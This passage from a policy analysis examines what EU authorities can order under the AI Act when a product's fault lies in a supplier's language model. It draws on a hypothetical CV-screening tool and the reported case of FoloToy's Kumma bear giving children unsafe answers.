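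A product authority may not need deeper access, since an ordinary account is usually enough to prove unequal treatment. Deeper access is more useful when outside tests find nothing but complaints continue, when the firm and the US company blame each other, or when one model may be causing the same fault in many products. In the last case, a single test could serve every authority concerned. Even then, a fixed version of the model and its word probabilities would usually be enough.

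### What would need a new rule

The Commission's powers under Implementing Regulation 2026/1755 already cover most of what these designs involve. It could use them to run a test in an enclave, but only to check the model company's own compliance or to investigate a systemic risk.

A national authority can obtain the firm's half of the test, but it has no clear power to make the US company retrieve an old model, return word probabilities or load weights into an enclave. The authority could ask the Commission to act under Article 88(2), or ask the company to take part voluntarily.

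The code of practice commits companies with the most capable models to give outside evaluators appropriate access, but that access is for assessing systemic risks, so it doesn't fill this gap. The supplier agreement under Article 25(4) of the AI Act is more promising because it has to cover the technical access the firm needs to comply. The firm could ask for a clause that lets an authority test the exact version the firm bought, although a small customer may not get one.

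A fairly narrow new rule could require model companies to keep, for a fixed period, each version they supply for high-risk products, publish its hash on release, and run an authority's sealed test on request. The authority would have no right to a copy of the weights. Legislators would have to decide how long the period lasts, who pays for the test, and whether the rule also covers companies that resell access to other developers' models.

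## What can an authority order when the fault lies in the model?

FoloToy, a company based in Singapore, sells a talking teddy bear called Kumma. A language model on another company's servers generates the bear's replies, so the product is built much like the CV tool. In November 2025, a consumer group reported that the bear gave children dangerous and sexual information. OpenAI, which supplied the model, cut off FoloToy's access within about a day. It acted under its own usage policies, not on a regulator's order.

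### What happened to the bear

*Trouble in Toyland 2025* (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025) reports on four AI toys that the US PIRG Education Fund bought, three of which it could test fully. One toy, a bear called Kumma, ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o by default, but its owner could choose another model on a website. With GPT-4o, the bear explained where to find knives, pills, matches and plastic bags. With Mistral Large, a French company's model, it gave step-by-step instructions for lighting a match. In short conversations about adult subjects, Kumma usually gave a little information and then changed the topic, but in conversations of ten minutes to an hour it discussed sexual practices in detail and brought up new ones itself.

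The other two toys, Curio's rocket and a robot called Miko 3, also ran on commercial language models but refused most of the same questions. Miko 3 remembered little or nothing from one prompt to the next, which limited how far a conversation could drift. Its maker could design it that way without changing the model.

PIRG published its findings on 13 November. OpenAI suspended FoloToy a day later without disclosing the terms, according to Ars Technica's *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids*. FoloToy stopped selling its toys while it reviewed their safety, and wrote in *Building AI Toys for Families* that this was "a choice" and "not a regulatory requirement". Murray and colleagues note that virtually all recalls in the United States are voluntary, because the product safety regulator has no automatic power to order them.

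The bear was back on sale within two weeks, and accounts differ on which model it then used. Landymore's *OpenAI Restores GPT Access for Teddy Bear That Recommended Pills and Knives* reported that the options on FoloToy's website included two versions of OpenAI's newer GPT-5.1. Gizmodo reported that the site still advertised GPT-4o. eNCA's *Singapore AI teddy back on sale after recall over sex chat scare* reported that the site named a chatbot from Coze, a platform owned by the Chinese company ByteDance. OpenAI didn't respond when Landymore asked whether it had lifted the suspension.

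In PIRG's 2026 tests, the bear had improved and cut off inappropriate conversations even during longer chats, according to Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026).

But OpenAI had removed only one customer's access, which did nothing about other toys. In December 2025, PIRG found similar behaviour in a toy rabbit made by Alilo, according to Landymore's *Another AI-Powered Children's Toy Just Got Caught Having Wildly Inappropriate Conversations*. Alilo advertised the rabbit as using GPT-4o mini, a smaller OpenAI model. OpenAI told Ars Technica that it was investigating whether Alilo was using its API. A model company can't easily cut off a seller it doesn't know about, for example one that buys access through a reseller. The rabbit failed PIRG's tests again in 2026.

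### Orders against the seller

An EU authority can compel a seller to do what FoloToy did voluntarily. Under Article 79 of the AI Act, if an authority has sufficient reason to think that an AI system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must evaluate whether the system complies with the Act, paying particular attention to risks to vulnerable groups. If the system doesn't comply, the authority must require the company to correct, withdraw or recall it within a period the authority sets, which can't exceed 15 working days.

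When a national authority acts, the company has to correct the system everywhere in the EU. If the company does too little, the authority can restrict or prohibit the system on its national market, or have it withdrawn or recalled. Under the European Commission's text of Article 74(4), authorities follow the procedures in a product's own EU safety law, such as the one for toys, if those procedures give equivalent protection.

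For the CV tool, the possible orders would have these effects.

| Order | Effect on the CV tool |
|---|---|
| Correction | The firm removes the penalty for career breaks |
| Restriction | The firm may offer the tool only on certain conditions, such as a recruiter reading every CV |
| Withdrawal | The firm stops supplying the tool to new customers |
| Recall | The firm disables the tool for employers who already use it |
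| Blocking | Internet companies restrict access to the firm's website |

The firm may argue that its tool complies because the Act sets no maximum gap between the scores of two similar applicants. But Article 82 lets the authority order a company to remove a risk that a high-risk system presents to people's health, safety or fundamental rights, even if the system meets every requirement.

### Recalling a hosted service

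A manufacturer that recalls a toaster has to find the owners and persuade them to send it back. The AI Act defines recall more broadly for AI systems, as any measure that aims to return the system to its provider, take it out of service or disable its use. The CV firm could disable every employer's account in minutes. FoloToy could take back its bears, or it could switch off the service behind them, and children could keep them as ordinary teddy bears.

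Disabling the CV tool would not reverse the rejections it had already influenced. The authority should also order the firm to tell employers which applications the tool scored while it had the fault, so that they can reconsider those applicants. The authority should copy the logs, system prompt and settings before the firm shuts anything down, because the firm might delete them along with the service.

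Blocking is a last resort against sellers that ignore orders, perhaps because they have no office in the EU. Under Article 14 of the 2019 market surveillance law, the risk must be serious and the authority must have no other effective means of removing it. The authority can first require the removal of online content about the product, or a warning to users. If nobody complies, it can require internet companies to restrict access to the "online interface", meaning the website or app through which customers reach the product. This would work well against the CV tool, which employers use through a website, but less well against Kumma, because bears already sold might still connect to FoloToy's servers.

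An authority might want the US company to close the firm's API account, as OpenAI closed FoloToy's, but it could probably only ask. The blocking power covers access to the seller's website or app, not to the US company's API. The US company might agree if its terms of service forbid unlawful uses.

### Correcting the product around the model

Fifteen working days is rarely long enough to retrain a large language model, test it and release it, but it may be long enough to change a product built on one. If outside tests point to the model as the source of the career-break penalty, the firm still has several options:

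- **Hide the gap.** The firm's software could replace job dates with total years of experience before the CV reaches the model. The model might still learn of the break from a sentence in the covering letter.
- **Change the instructions.** The system prompt could tell the model to ignore career breaks. This is quick, but the model may not follow the instruction consistently.
- **Change the model.** The firm could switch to another model, or to an earlier version if the supplier still offers one. The replacement may have faults of its own.
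- **Narrow the product.** The tool could extract qualifications from each CV and leave the scoring to recruiters.

The authority should specify the result it wants and let the firm choose the method. For example, it could require the tool to treat matched CVs with and without a career break alike, within a stated margin, in a test the authority runs itself. If the authority instead dictated the wording of a prompt, and the firm used it but the tool still marked down career breaks, the authority would struggle to hold the firm responsible.

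The authority should also retest the product some weeks later, because a first correction may not work, and the firm can undo a correction for every customer as easily as it can deliver one. Alilo said in December 2025 that it was conducting a rigorous review, but PIRG concluded a year later that "whatever fix Alilo put in place has proven insufficient", as Daily Voice reported.

If none of these changes works, the firm has to withdraw the tool, even though it didn't cause the fault and can't repair it.

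### Measures against the model

The firm can complain to the Commission about the US company under Article 89(2). Its complaint must set out the facts, the provisions it believes the US company has broken, and its reasons. If the Commission opens proceedings because of the complaint, its implementing regulation requires it to hear the firm's views before closing them without deciding to impose a fine. But the firm has to allege a breach of the Act, and the model's penalty for career breaks isn't obviously one. The firm would have a better case if the US company had known about the penalty and left it out of the information it must give its customers. A complaint doesn't suspend the authority's order against the firm.

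Article 93 lets the Commission request three kinds of measure from a model provider:

- steps to comply with its duties under Articles 53 and 54, such as documenting the model and appointing a representative in the EU
- measures to reduce a systemic risk, if an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about one
- restricting the model's availability, withdrawing it or recalling it.

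A provider that doesn't comply risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Before requesting a measure, the Commission may hold a structured dialogue with the provider. If the provider of a model with systemic risk offers commitments, the Commission can make them binding. It can reopen closed proceedings if the provider breaks those commitments.

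For the career-break penalty, the Commission could most easily use the first kind of measure and require the US company to describe the fault in the information it gives customers. Every recruitment firm using the model would then know what to test and correct, though the model itself would not be repaired. The second kind probably wouldn't apply to unfair scoring. Withdrawing the model would end the penalty but would also disable translation services, coding assistants and other products that have nothing wrong with them, so the Commission would struggle to justify it as proportionate.

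A recall would achieve even less against an open-weight model. The developer could take down the download page, but thousands of companies might already have copies. Authorities would then have to deal with each product's seller separately.

In an emergency, the Commission can act before it opens formal proceedings. Article 5(3) of Implementing Regulation 2026/1755 allows interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, when two conditions are met:

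1. The matter is urgent because of a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the AI Act protects.
2. The Commission finds, on a first view of the evidence, that the model provider has broken the Act.

A dangerous product might satisfy the first condition but not the second. If a toy like Kumma were on sale in Europe, its conversations with children could make the case urgent enough, but they wouldn't by themselves show that OpenAI had broken its duties as a model provider. The company might also challenge the Commission's power to take a model off the market. The regulation names two provisions of the Act as its main legal basis, which concern model evaluations and the procedure for fining model providers. A provider could argue that neither allows the Commission to create such a power.

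### One fault in hundreds of products

Suppose 200 recruitment tools in the EU use the US company's model, and an authority needs ten working days to test each one and issue an order. That comes to 2,000 working days, or about nine years for one inspector. Repairing the model once might make most of those orders unnecessary.

The authorities must first find out that they are dealing with the same fault. When an authority restricts a product under Article 79(5), it must notify the Commission and the other member states. The notification covers the product's origin and supply chain, the alleged fault, the risk and the company's arguments. If the inspector includes the name and version of the model, colleagues elsewhere can look for other products that use it. EU authorities also share case files through a common database and use a rapid alert system for serious risks.

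Other authorities and the Commission have three months to object to the measure, or 30 days if the case concerns a prohibited practice. If nobody objects, the measure counts as justified and every member state must take appropriate action against the same product. If somebody objects, the Commission decides. The outcome doesn't settle what should happen to a rival's tool, which may use the same model without showing the same fault. For example, at least three of the four toys that PIRG bought for testing in 2025 seemed to rely partly on OpenAI's technology, but their safeguards differed greatly.

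Authorities can divide the work through a joint investigation under Article 74(11), with the AI Office coordinating. They could write one set of matched CVs, translate it and run it on all 200 tools. The 2019 law lets each authority use the results in its own cases. However, to open a joint investigation, authorities must already have evidence of a serious risk in at least two member states. It is uncertain whether a few points' difference in score is a "serious" risk, a term that product law reserves for dangers requiring rapid intervention. A joint investigation also doesn't produce a joint order, so each authority still has to hear the firms it supervises and give reasons for each decision.

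In the United States, states and retailers have restricted AI toys as a category. *Amazon pulls AI toys over child safety concerns* (Giella, 2026) reports that California has banned the manufacture and sale of certain chatbot toys for children under 16 for four years from January 2027, and that New York has a similar five-year ban for children aged 12 and under from February. Amazon removed toys from at least eight brands in early December 2026. Such measures save regulators from testing every toy, but they also affect the better ones. The brands Amazon removed included Miko, whose robot had refused to answer most of PIRG's dangerous questions.

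### Who should make the correction?

One view is that the seller should correct the fault, because it chose the model and decided what to use it for. The toys support this view, because an answer about sex that is acceptable in a chatbot for adults becomes a fault when it comes from a teddy bear, and FoloToy decided to put the model in one. According to Landymore, FoloToy also told PIRG that it used its own moderation system instead of OpenAI's filters.

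The opposing view is that only the model's developer can repair a fault at its source. OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations, as Murray and colleagues point out. A toymaker can shorten the conversations or filter the answers, but it can't retrain the model. R.J. Cross, who led PIRG's research, criticises AI companies that say their chatbots aren't for children but leave "unvetted third parties" to make them safe. Gardhouse and colleagues make a related argument about AI agents. They think requiring companies to disclose information to each other doesn't solve the problem when responsibility is divided among many of them.

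Kumma's recovery doesn't settle whether the seller corrected the fault without help or adopted a repair that the model's developer had already made. FoloToy credits new safeguards in its own cloud software, while Landymore suspected that most of the improvement came from replacing GPT-4o with a newer model. Nobody has published a test of the old model with the new safeguards, which would show how much each change contributed.

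Repairing the model also has risks. An update meant to remove the career-break penalty could change how thousands of other products behave, and their sellers would have to test them again. The update could also overcorrect. Overcorrection is one possible reason most of the newer models in Gao, Jiang and Yan's hiring tests favoured applicants with typically Black names.

The seller is the right target for an urgent order, because it can change or switch off its product within days and applicants shouldn't have to wait for a new model. Who should make a lasting repair depends on the fault. If the model's behaviour is harmful only in a particular use, as with Kumma's conversations about sex, the seller should keep the model out of that use. If the behaviour is wrong almost anywhere, as an unjustified penalty for career breaks would be, it makes little sense for 200 firms to work around it separately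 while the US company leaves it in place.

Under the AI Act, an authority can readily issue an urgent order, but it has little power to secure a lasting repair. Neither the national authority nor the Commission has a clear power to make the US company repair its model, unless the fault amounts to a systemic risk or a breach of the model provider's own duties. The inspector can order the CV firm to correct its tool and can send the test results to the AI Office. The AI Office can raise them with the US company, but the company largely decides whether to change the model.
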